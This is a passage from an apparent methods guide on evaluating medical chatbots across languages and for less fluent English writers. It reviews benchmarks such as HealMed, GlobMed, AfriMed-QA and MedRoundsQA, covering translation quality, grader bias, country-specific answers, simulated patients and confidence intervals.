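Machine translation is the cheapest way to produce test cases in other languages. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, used it to build GlobMed, a collection of more than 800,000 medical questions and statements in 20 languages. Software picked out the medical terms in each original text and looked them up in a dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs. A language model then wrote a draft, a second step criticized it, and a third produced the final version. The dictionary covered only eight languages with plenty of written material, so the model had no dictionary for Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu or Wolof.

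Bilingual clinicians can correct machine translations of test cases. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with machine translations of 1,000 English cases into eight languages, and two medical experts checked each translation against the English. The experts' instructions warned of errors such as turning "bachelor's degree" into "single man's degree". The 23 experts did 16,000 readings, about 700 each, and the project took two years.

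Correct wording can still sound foreign to local doctors, because medical usage differs between countries. A Japanese clinician on the project preferred Japanese terms but kept the English names of tests such as CT and MRI. A Thai clinician kept far more English, because long chemical names can be harder to recognize in Thai letters. Even a good Zulu translation of a question about American treatment guidelines still tests knowledge of American guidelines.

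Local doctors can also write new cases, which brings in local diseases, drugs and ways of describing symptoms. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) recruited 621 contributors for *AfriMed-QA* and paid them between $5 and $100 an hour. But a new case has no matching version in another language, so if a system scores lower on the local cases, they may simply be harder.

### The same 1,000 cases in nine languages

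*HealMed* covers English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. In each language, 300 cases are multiple-choice exam questions and 400 are open questions. The other 300 are pairs of statements, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first.

The team ran 14 models on the exam questions and statement pairs. Five were proprietary, the newest of them released in June 2026. The rest were open models, including three with extra medical training. These are the average accuracies for eight of the models over the six sets of exam questions and statement pairs:

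| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 86.2% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 78.6% |
| o4-mini | 87.4% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8% | 82.3% | 82.1% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 49.8% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 76.9% | 68.2% | 60.7% | 41.0% |
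| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.0% | 70.4% | 45.3% | 25.7% |

The five proprietary models, in the top rows, showed little language gap. None lost more than 6 points in Thai or Swahili. The team measured the gap as average accuracy in the six languages with the most digital text minus average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap was 1.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, with the other three proprietary models in between. For the open models it ranged from 9.7 points (Gemma 3) to 26.8 (Qwen2.5), although those two had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%. The three models with medical training still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

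Grouping Thai with Zulu understates the problem. Across all 14 models, the average loss from English was 5.9 points in Thai, about the same as in Japanese (6.1) and Chinese (6.5), but 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. Even the proprietary models lost between 6 and 13 points from English to Zulu.

Some of their losses on individual tasks were larger. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 74 of 75 MedQA questions correctly in English (98.7%) and 59 in Zulu (78.7%), too large a difference to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 90.7% to 73.3% on HeadQA, a set of Spanish exam questions, and from 78.7% to 62.7% on MMLU-Pro, which has harder reasoning questions. Gemini 3 Flash dropped most on MedNLI, the statement pairs from hospital notes, from 91.3% to 76.7%. GPT-5.4 was the steadiest but still lost 10.7 points on MMLU-Pro. A hospital in Durban should therefore test a model on the task it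 will use it for, even if the model's average score hardly changes.

Very low scores can be a poor measure of how much medicine a model knows in a given language. Without its step-by-step reasoning mode, Qwen3 32B got one of 75 Zulu questions right on MedExpQA, another Spanish exam set. Random guessing would have produced at least 15 right answers. The model had to reply with a single letter and probably often failed to do so, which is still a failure for the user.

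Ten of the models also answered the open-ended questions, and GPT-5.5 graded their answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the better-resourced languages and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both groups. All eight open models scored lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, with Qwen2.5 dropping by 1.35 points. Much of the problem was poor use of the language. Across the ten models, 64% of Zulu answers had a problem with medical terms, and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed languages in a confusing way.

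All these cases are single questions, but in a conversation, language can also affect what a model asks. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, had three Qwen2.5 models conduct pre-visit interviews with patients simulated by another language model. In Korean, the models asked about a wider range of symptoms and collected more of the facts that diagnostic guidelines call for. In English, they kept returning to one symptom, yet a separate model made more correct diagnoses from those conversations, so which language did better depends on whether the history or the diagnosis is scored.

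### What the experts' corrections changed

The *HealMed* team kept the uncorrected machine translations, so they could run the same models on the corrected and uncorrected versions of each case. For the exam questions and statement pairs, they subtracted any change in the English scores, where the text was identical, and averaged the size of the remaining changes, ignoring direction. The average change was 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, and smaller in each of the other five languages.

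Correcting the translations raised scores on MedNLI by 3.4 points in Chinese and 3.3 in Swahili, but lowered scores on other combinations of language and task. A clumsy translation can make a question harder, but it can also make it easier, for instance if the literal wording stays closer to the English that a model handles best.

The team concluded that tests built only on machine translation may not separate a model's limits from the translator's. That is plausible for Thai, where the reviewers changed 9.1% of the words, but less so for Zulu, where scores moved the most but reviewers changed only 1.1%. The experts had rated the machine translations at about 4.7 out of 5 for both accuracy and fluency.

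Chance may account for much of the Zulu figure. Each model answered each question once, mostly at a setting that lets its answers vary between tries. If a model switched between right and wrong on 15 of 75 questions by chance alone, its score would move by about 4 points on average, up or down. Models that are unsure of a language probably switch more often. The English scores changed by only 0.2 points on average, but rises and falls cancel out in that average, while the figures for the other languages count the size of each change regardless of direction. Running each version several times would show how much of the change came from the corrections.

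For the open questions, the team compared five models, and correction lowered the score in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. The average change was only 0.06 to 0.12 points on the five-point scale. The team suspects that GPT-5.5, which graded the answers, favors those that match the literal phrasing of a machine translation.

Translation errors and chance could produce a 5-point difference between English and Thai, but they can't explain the large gaps, such as Qwen2.5 losing 51 points in Zulu when Gemini 3 Flash lost 8 on the same text.

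### Languages with even less written material

Yang and colleagues tested more models and harder languages. They ran 56 models from 2024 and 2025 in 12 languages, again on exam questions and statement pairs, and repeated every test five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy at 77.3%, followed by o4-mini at 77.2% and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, at 76.0%. The best open model, gpt-oss-120B, reached 74.7%, while the weakest managed about 15%.

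Those averages cover up what happened in Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, and Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal. These are results from the first run on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.9% | 75.9% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 71.1% | 65.8% | 52.4% | 36.9% |
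| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.4% | 73.3% | 66.8% | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.3% | 61.5% | 43.3% | 30.5% | 11.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest English score in this table but scored nearly 49 points lower in Wolof. A buyer in Dakar who relied on the English scores would choose it over Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was almost twice as accurate in Wolof. Newer models have replaced all five and may do better. But the finding that proprietary models stay similarly accurate across languages comes from a test without Wolof or Yoruba, so it may not apply to those languages.

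Poor translation could explain part of the drop. Yang and colleagues report expert ratings of their translations for six languages, but not for Wolof or Zulu. Poor translation can't explain the whole drop, because Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63% of the Wolof questions correctly, so most of them must have made sense.

The language a question was originally written in also seems to matter. On sets written in English, most models did significantly worse in nearly every other language, including widely written ones, but on sets written in Spanish, the gaps among widely written languages were much smaller. Some of the apparent advantage of English may therefore come from using the original text, which has no translation errors and may have been in the models' training data.

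Further training on translated cases narrowed the gaps. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on GlobMed, its average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 62.2%, with large gains in the four African languages. Ordinary medical training improved accuracy less reliably. MedGemma 27B scored 6 points higher than the general model it came from, but several other medical models scored lower than the general models they came from.

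### When the grader changes with the language

Exam questions need no judgment to score. Open answers do, and one of the tests by Yang and colleagues shows how easily a change of grader can pass for a difference between languages. They took 30 HealthBench conversations and put them into six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 answered all of them:

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Grader |
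|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.44 | 0.51 | GPT-5.5 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.66 | Two medical experts |
| Japanese | 0.62 | 0.72 | Two medical experts |
| Korean | 0.69 | 0.72 | Two medical experts |
| Swahili | 0.68 | 0.66 | Two medical experts |
| Yoruba | 0.54 | 0.61 | Two medical experts |

On these figures, both models gave their worst answers in English. That would be strange for DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 17 points lower in Korean than in English on MMLU-Pro. Yang and colleagues conclude that differences between languages persist in open-ended questions, but the grader changed along with the language, and the design cannot separate their effects. If GPT-5.5, which graded the English answers, marks more strictly than the physicians who graded the others, English will come last even when the answers are equally good.

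Some evidence suggests that a model's grading changes with the language of the answers. *HealMed* used GPT-5.5 as a grader and compared its marks with those of medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. On the five-point scale, GPT-5.5's marks were 0.76 lower than the experts' in Japanese and 0.44 lower in Chinese, but almost the same in Thai. These differences can't simply be added to the English HealthBench scores, because the scales and rubrics differ.

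Scores in the five expert-graded languages can't safely be compared with each other either, because each language had its own pair of experts. Gemini's 0.52 in French and 0.69 in Korean may reflect stricter grading in French. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two models within one language, since the same experts graded both on the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than Gemini in every language except Swahili, though 30 cases is a small sample for ranking them.

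Using a single grader for every language would be better, but its strictness can still vary by language, as GPT-5.5's did relative to experts when it graded all the open questions in *HealMed*. The average drop from English to Japanese was at most 0.27 points, smaller than the 0.76-point disagreement between GPT-5.5 and the experts about the Japanese answers. The drops in Swahili (0.94) and Zulu (1.26) are more believable because the exam questions show the same pattern, but *HealMed* didn't compare the grader with experts in either language.

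A sounder design would have both kinds of grader mark a shared sample of answers in every language, including English. Yang and colleagues could do this with their existing answers by asking physicians to grade the 60 English ones. If the physicians also scored English well below Korean, the gap would be more likely to be real. Having some bilingual physicians grade both languages would help further.

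A study of dental emergencies has the same weakness but a less dramatic result. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* (Bashah, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots from March 1 to 7, 2026: Gemini 3.1, Kimi K2.5, ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.20. Bilingual dental professionals translated 130 questions into Arabic and Chinese. Each chatbot answered every question daily with two kinds of prompt, giving 27,300 answers. The chatbots were right 93.5% of the time in English and 92.7% in the other two languages combined.

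The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but that calculation treats 27,300 answers to the same 130 questions as independent. Different people also graded each language, and slightly stricter graders could produce a gap of less than one point. All three languages scored about 93%, which is the useful finding. Grading differences could hide a large gap only if the Arabic and Chinese graders were very lenient.

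### When the right answer depends on the country

A reference answer that is right in one country can be wrong in another, however well the test case is translated. Suppose a parent writes that a four-year-old has had a fever since yesterday but is drinking and playing. In Norway, watching the child at home is reasonable advice. In a part of Uganda where malaria is common, the child needs a malaria test promptly.

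The drugs doctors can prescribe also differ between countries. Metamizole is a common painkiller in Brazil, but doctors in the United States can't prescribe it. Olatunji and colleagues give other reasons why answers vary. Some communities may give children vaccines such as HPV earlier or later because access is difficult. Cancer patients often reach a doctor much later than in Western countries, which changes what should happen at the first visit. The best treatment also depends on which medicines and diagnostic equipment a clinic has.

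A test case therefore needs a country as well as a language, and its reference answer should name the guideline it follows and the guideline's date. Cases often match the users' language but not their country. Spanish cases from Mexico, for example, would be in the right language for the Texas clinic network but would have the wrong drugs, prices and emergency number. If a case leaves out the country, the scorer can check whether the system asks for it, as with a missing age. Without a country field, a system can lose marks for an answer that is correct where it is used, as the Indian chatbot Myna Bolo did under American criteria.

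### AfriMed-QA

AfriMed-QA is a large set of test cases written from scratch for Africa. Its 15,275 questions are all in English and come from contributors in 16 countries, most of them African. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, more than 1,200 need a short written answer, and 10,000 are the kind that patients ask. Contributors had to use African sources and could not copy from US exam preparation materials. For each patient question, they received a prompt about one of 472 conditions or complaints common in African communities and wrote what someone might ask a local doctor.

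Olatunji and colleagues tested 30 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They compared accuracy on the expert-written exam questions with accuracy on MedQA's US exam questions:

| Model | US exam questions | African exam questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% | −8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% | −5.6 |
| Llama 3 405B | 80.7% | 76.3% | −4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 56.3% | −1.2 |
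| Gemma 2 27B | 62.1% | 64.5% | +2.4 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 58.6% | 66.6% | +8.0 |

Of the 29 models with both scores, 21 did worse on the African questions and eight did better. The strongest models had some of the largest drops. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the models' training data favored Western medicine. They may be right, but the two sets contain different questions, and the African ones may be harder for reasons unrelated to Africa. The models were also more accurate on questions that mention an African place than on the expert questions in general, the opposite of what we would expect if they lacked local knowledge. However, trainees wrote most of the questions that mention an African place, and these may have been easier.

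The results by country have a similar problem, because the countries contributed different mixes of specialties. GPT-4o scored 87% on questions from Kenya, 85% on those from Malawi, 82% for Ghana, 73% for Nigeria and 70% for South Africa. All 54 South African questions are about pediatrics, a specialty in which the models generally did worse, while many of the Nigerian questions are about pathology and obstetrics. These scores therefore can't show that GPT-4o knows less about South African medicine than about Kenyan medicine.

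Llama 3 405B's published score of 26% for Nigeria is probably a mistake. The model scored between 70% and 85% everywhere else. Nigeria supplied 1,452 of the 3,910 expert questions, so a score of 26% there would lower the model's overall accuracy to about 60%. The published overall figure is 76%, which fits a Nigerian score of about 70%. The same check works for any table of group scores, because the average of the scores, weighted by group size, must equal the overall score.

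The human ratings are better evidence of whether local knowledge was the problem. Clinicians rated the correctness of answers to the exam questions without knowing who or what had written them, and marked the questions that required African expertise. GPT-4o averaged 4.76 out of 5 on those questions and 4.72 on all questions, so its answers were no worse where local knowledge mattered. For the patient questions, members of the public rated GPT-4o's answers 4.3 for relevance but only 1.9 for reflecting the African context. That low rating doesn't always indicate a fault, because many health questions don't need local detail, but advice that is correct in general can still recommend a test that the nearest clinic doesn't offer.

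AfriMed-QA tests location without changing the language, while *HealMed* changes the language and keeps the medical content the same. A clinic in Senegal needs to know how both affect accuracy. It could have local doctors write cases in Wolof and translate them into French and English. If a system does well on the English version and badly on the Wolof one, the language is the likely problem. If it fails in all three, the system may lack local medical knowledge, or the cases may be hard for any system. WorldMedQA-V, a 2025 set of 568 exam questions from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain, allows part of this comparison because it pairs each original question with an English version.

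## Testing with patients who write less fluently

Translated test cases reveal nothing about how well a system serves patients who write in English but are still learning it.

Low fluency can change a message in several ways, which the man in the insurance example can illustrate. His chest pain has spread to his left arm, and he is sweating.

- His spelling and grammar may suffer: "I have presure in chest since 40 minute, it go to left arm and I sweating." All the facts are still there.
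- He may choose the wrong word. Spanish uses *pecho* for both chest and breast, so he might write that his breast hurts. A spelling checker won't catch this, and breast pain suggests different illnesses.
- He may say less: "I have pain in chest." He leaves out the arm and the sweating because he can't describe them or because every sentence takes effort.

The short message needs its own reference answer, just like a case with a missing age.

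Health literacy, the ability to find, understand and describe health information, is separate from fluency. For example, a cardiologist from Brazil may know the medical terms but make mistakes with verbs when writing in English.

Researchers have varied fluency and health literacy in different ways. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) edited patients' messages, for example by adding typos. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate patients with different levels of education and English. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reworded health questions to suggest high or low health literacy. Outside medicine, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) produced requests for writing help at set levels of English.

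| Method | Spelling and grammar | Choice of words | How much the person says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, changed capitals (Gourabathina and colleagues) | Changed at random | Same | Same |
| Uncertain or colorful tone (Gourabathina and colleagues) | Same | Changed | Nearly the same |
| Simulated patients (Mohamed and colleagues) | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Low-literacy wording (Xu and colleagues) | Looser sentences | Changed | Somewhat less context |
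| Set levels of English (Zhou and colleagues) | Changed | Changed | Changed, with its own rating |

### Typos, spaces and tone

Gourabathina and colleagues collected 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, leaving out cases in which the patient's gender could matter medically. They made nine edited versions of each message. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender. The other seven added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, an uncertain tone ("I think", "maybe") or a colorful one ("Oh god", "really"), or put all the text in lower case or capitals.

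The four models were GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med-20B, all from 2023 or 2024 and long since replaced. The researchers checked whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get some other clinical resource. They ran every version three times and subtracted the changes in advice that occurred when the message stayed the same. These are the increases that remained for advice on managing at home, in percentage points:

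| Edit | Advice changed | Changed toward less care | Wrongly changed toward less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The paper sums up the first column as a shift of about 7 to 9%. The last column matters more for safety because it counts people the model wrongly told to stay at home after the edit. That column covers fewer cases, since clinicians' answers were available for only part of each set. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the extra under-triage.

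The typos had one of the smaller effects on safety. They made the advice less stable, but the 1.0-point shift toward recommending less care was within the margin of error. Writing in lower case did more harm, although many fluent people text that way. These results are hard to interpret as a measure of what happens to people with limited English.

The inserted typos are also unlike a learner's mistakes. A program added or replaced letters at a random 3% of positions, which changed about one word in six and produced strings such as "feWw" and "somekthing". Someone learning English is more likely to drop "the", use the wrong tense or translate a phrase word for word, and those mistakes follow patterns that depend on the person's first language. Phones also correct many misspellings before a message is sent but leave wrong words that are spelled correctly. The typo test is a fair check for the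 effects of careless typing or a damaged keyboard.

When extra spaces were added to the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Spaces carry no information about the patient, so this gap is strange and worrying. However, the women and men in these sets had different complaints, and the spaces may cause more errors for some complaints than for others. Adding the same spaces to the gender-swapped messages would separate the effect of gender from that of the complaint, because each complaint would then appear once with a woman and once with a man.

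The researchers also tested seven of the edits on 1,333 diagnostic cases, most of them from US medical exam questions, both as written vignettes and as conversations. Every edit lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. In the longer conversations, typos lowered it by 6.5 points, but swapping the patient's gender, which is unrelated to fluency, lowered it by 7.4. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general brittleness and don't claim that any particular edit reliably shifts the advice in one direction. Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the public exam questions in training and did best on the familiar wording.

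### The same illness, described by different patients

In a conversation, the system can ask for what the patient left out. MedRoundsQA tests this with 1,387 diagnostic cases from medical exams and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Mohamed and colleagues turned each case into a record with 24 fields, such as when the symptoms started and whether the patient smokes. DeepSeek-Chat played the patient, answering from the record without seeing the diagnosis. Another model played the doctor and could ask questions for up to 20 turns before giving a diagnosis.

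The researchers tested 15 models in the role of doctor, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The newest dated from early 2026. The models diagnosed between 33% and 72% of cases correctly when given the whole record at once. When they had to ask for the facts, accuracy fell by 13 to 39 percentage points. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest accuracy in conversation, at 42%.

The same case could be replayed with a different patient. Patients had one of six levels of education, from being unable to read to having medical training, and accuracy rose by about 7 to 8 points from the lowest level to the highest. That is a large gap when even the best model gets fewer than half of the cases right.

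Mohamed and colleagues also tested three levels of English: very limited, accented and native. They plot these results without giving the numbers, but describe a substantial drop for very limited English and a smaller one for accented English. Their graph therefore shows the direction of fluency's effect, but the 7 to 8 points shouldn't be quoted as its size.

The education gap is hard to interpret because the conversation changed with the patient's education, even though the record stayed the same. The patient with elementary schooling is instructed to say one to three sentences at a time. The patient with medical training is instructed to say five to eight, in precise medical terms, and may suggest a diagnosis. In one sample, a patient with a graduate degree wonders whether she has cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. She is played by a language model with extensive medical knowledge,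 so her suggestions may help the model playing the doctor reach a diagnosis.

The general instructions contradict this by telling every patient to draw no medical conclusions. The prompts alone don't show which instruction the model followed, but the transcripts would. An evaluator could count the facts and suggested diagnoses in each conversation, then compare results across education levels using only conversations that contained the same facts and no suggested diagnoses. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be what the patients said, while a remaining gap would point to how they said it.

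One published example suggests that what a patient mentions affects the diagnosis. A patient with heart failure and low health literacy talks about eating too much salt, and the model diagnoses a stomach problem. When a better-educated version of the same patient mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asks about breathlessness when lying down and correctly diagnoses heart failure. A doctor would also find the second patient easier to diagnose, though a good one would ask the first patient about swelling. Three resident physicians who questioned the simulated patient on 60 hard cases were right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for five of the models, and asked fewer questions.

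### Plain questions and thinner answers

Xu and colleagues studied 60 easier, low-risk questions, such as what the age limits are for the HPV vaccine or why hives itch. They wrote each one in English and Chinese, formally and casually, and to reflect high or low health literacy. Different openings and added remarks brought the total to 4,320 prompts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B answered all of them.

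A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored how much useful information each answer left out, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Low-literacy wording made scores worse for every model, by 0.12 points on average. Casual wording made almost no difference. Chinese answers were slightly more complete than English ones overall, so the less complete answers were not simply an effect of using a language other than English.

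An effect of 0.12 is small next to the differences between models, whose average scores ranged from 2.16 for DeepSeek to 2.95 for Llama. Two medically trained reviewers also checked 230 answers and found no factual errors. People who asked in plain words got slightly less explanation and fewer concrete next steps. Whether that matters depends on what is left out. Someone with hives doesn't need to know how mast cells release histamine, but does need to know that a swollen throat is an emergency.

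When the researchers told the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the wording, Claude's score improved by 0.18 points and Qwen's by 0.13. DeepSeek's score worsened by 0.05, so a developer who adds such an instruction should rerun the test.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to separating the parts of fluency, though they tested requests to edit text, write an email or compose a story. They had Qwen3-32B translate real Chinese prompts into English at chosen levels of content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). They then collected 34 open-weight models' answers to 5,000 versions.

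For each additional point on one of these ratings, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on average on a five-point scale. For comparison, answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics had the largest effects, while vocabulary and grammar mattered less. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but a poorly organized request tended to get a poorly organized reply.

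Requests at the lowest content level are meant to contain ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". Worse answers to them are expected, and are little evidence of how models treat people who express a clear idea in weak English. In comparisons between requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still improved the answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. It is therefore risky to assume that any single effect would be the same size in medicine. The prompts were also machine translations, so they may reflect how a language model imitates bad English rather than how people write it.

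### Simulated patients and real people

A simulated patient can cheaply present the same illness many times, but an evaluator who uses one in place of less fluent patients needs to know whether it behaves as they do. Mohamed and colleagues tested whether candidate models stuck to the patient's record, but not whether they behaved like less fluent patients. They also compared three models in the patient's role on 100 cases, with GPT-4o as the doctor. GPT-4o's accuracy was 29% to 31% whichever model played the patient. The choice of simulator hardly affected accuracy, but all three could be unrealistic in the same way.

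Xu and colleagues also collected 300 real health posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that left out more information on the invented prompts also tended to leave out more on the real posts, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.87 based on ten points (five models in two languages). This supports using the invented prompts to rank models, but it doesn't test the finding about health literacy, which would require comparing real posts by people with high and low literacy.

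*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), cited by Mohamed and colleagues, reports a randomized study with 1,298 participants. Language models alone identified the conditions in 94.9% of medical scenarios, but participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These totals combine all participants, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop came from low fluency or limited education.

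That loss of at least 60 points is larger than the loss of 13 to 39 points in MedRoundsQA. The comparison is rough because the cases, models and tasks differ. The model had to name the illness in MedRoundsQA, whereas the person had to name it in the randomized study, so a correct suggestion from the model didn't help if the person overlooked it or didn't believe it.

For a patient with limited English, reading the answer may be as difficult as writing the question. None of the tests with edited messages or simulated patients measures whether patients can understand the answer. A chatbot could respond correctly in four dense paragraphs and get full marks, even if the patient missed the sentence about going to the hospital that night.

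### What less fluent patients do in practice

Larsson, Siira and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, interviewed 14 Swedish health workers in spring 2023 about an online triage tool. The tool was a questionnaire with a free-text field, and it used a statistical model to rate urgency and suggest diagnoses. Patients using it had a similar task to patients using a chatbot.

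One nurse described parents who write that a child has spots or a fever "and no more". She said people who speak other languages very rarely use the tool properly, and just write a greeting and ask to speak English. Taking their history could then take 20 minutes or more, compared with the standard triage time of 15. Other staff thought the long questionnaire put patients off, especially those with weaker writing or digital skills. These are staff impressions, and the researchers didn't interview the patients or count the blank forms.

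Patients may leave things out for reasons other than language. Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Beyond Language*, review evidence that people with limited English hold back information because of stigma, fear of judgment or distrust of institutions. For their own study, they interviewed 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients in the United States. A simulated patient that truthfully answers every question its record covers does not reproduce this behavior.

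Patients who avoid one tool may still accept another. For *Understanding Acceptability of AI Triage Tools Amongst Underserved Populations*, Litchfield, Delanerolle and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven Bengali speakers in Birmingham, England, about AmarDoctor, a prototype that lets patients describe symptoms aloud in Bengali dialects and sends the doctor an English summary. The interviewees welcomed it, and several liked the idea of raising a sensitive problem without speaking to a receptionist. One man complained that when he phoned for an appointment, staff told him to use the booking app and hung up.

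They also worried about the translation. One woman feared that the tool might not have the right English word for a symptom in her dialect, and another said the summary must be "detailed, not too short". Tests of such a tool could therefore also check how many of the patient's facts appear in the summary the doctor reads.

Seven volunteers can't represent Birmingham's Bangladeshi population, and this group probably leaves out the people with the least English. All seven spoke at least some English, and two of the five who gave their details had postgraduate degrees. Recruitment was difficult, and the researchers worked through a Ramadan event and community organizations. Some women could take part only after senior men in the family had agreed.

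### Why usage logs contain few of their messages

If less fluent patients avoid a tool or leave its form almost empty, the tool's log will contain few usable messages from them. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that patients with limited English used video visits and online portals less than other patients during and after the COVID-19 pandemic.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 write English with difficulty. Half of the fluent patients use its chatbot, but only a quarter of the less fluent ones do. The log then holds messages from 450 fluent patients and 25 less fluent ones, so the less fluent group makes up 10% of the patients but only 5.3% of the chatbot's users. The developer then deletes very short messages because they seem useless for testing. If this removes 20 fluent patients and 10 less fluent ones from the log, the less fluent group's share falls to 15 out of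 445, or 3.4%.

Such cleaning is normal. Zhou and colleagues dropped the shortest 5% of their prompts, kept only 30% of those under 30 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and removed prompts that mixed languages. They had good reason, since the fluency of a few words is hard to rate. But an evaluator drawing test cases from a medical log should keep short messages like "my child has fever" and messages that are half in Spanish.

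A clinic should therefore count its less fluent patients from its register and interpreter requests more than from the log. Conversations that end after one message are worth checking, though a patient may have left because the first answer was all they needed.

### Building and checking fluency variants

The safest way to get realistic messages is to ask people from the target population to write them. The following procedure could work for the Texas clinic network and its patients who are learning English.

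1. Recruit people through community organizations and those who already help patients, pay them, and offer evening sessions. Record each person's first language, education and own rating of their English, and have two language teachers rate a writing sample. Education and fluency need separate fields because either can affect the message.

2. Present each case without English text, so that the writers can't copy its wording. A recording in Spanish or a set of pictures will do. Ask them to write to the chatbot on their own phone, and note whether they used autocorrect or a translation app.

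3. Have a clinician list the facts in the case that affect the advice, then mark which ones appear in each message. Someone who knows both languages should mark wrong words separately from spelling and grammar mistakes.

4. Use the patterns in these messages to make controlled versions of other cases. One version should be fluent and complete, one should have typical mistakes but all the facts, one should be fluent with some facts missing, and one should have both problems. Wrong words can form a further set, because they may change the apparent illness.

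5. Write a separate reference answer for the versions with missing facts.

6. Mix the constructed messages with real ones and ask other learners and bilingual clinicians to pick out the constructed ones. If they can do so much more often than chance, the versions need more work. The clinicians should also confirm that each complete version still describes the same illness.

7. Run every version several times, as with other counterfactual pairs, to see how much the answers vary by chance.

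The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Share of safe, correct advice | All facts included | Some facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 90% | 74% |
| English with a learner's mistakes | 88% | 66% |

The mistakes alone lowered accuracy by 2 points and the missing facts alone by 16. Together they lowered it by 24, more than the sum of 18, so this system performs especially badly when a message is both short and in weak English. Correcting the patient's spelling would help little. The developer should first check whether the chatbot asks for the missing facts, and whether a learner of English can understand its questions.

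As a final check, some of the writers can take new cases through a full conversation with the system and then explain, in Spanish, what they would do next. The evaluator can run the same cases with a simulated patient and compare how many facts the patients mentioned, how many gave up, and how often the final decision was safe. If the simulated patients mention nine facts in ten and the real ones mention half, the simulator reveals too much, and scores based on it will be too high for this group.

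## How many cases each group needs

The clinic network imagined earlier has 20 test cases about patients aged 65 or over. If a chatbot gets 16 right, its measured accuracy for older patients is 80%. A different 20 cases might have given 65% or 95%, so the network needs to know how far to trust the 80% figure and how many more cases would make it useful.

### The interval around a score

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests with fresh cases, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for tests of language models. If a system gets a share p of n cases right, the interval is

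p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

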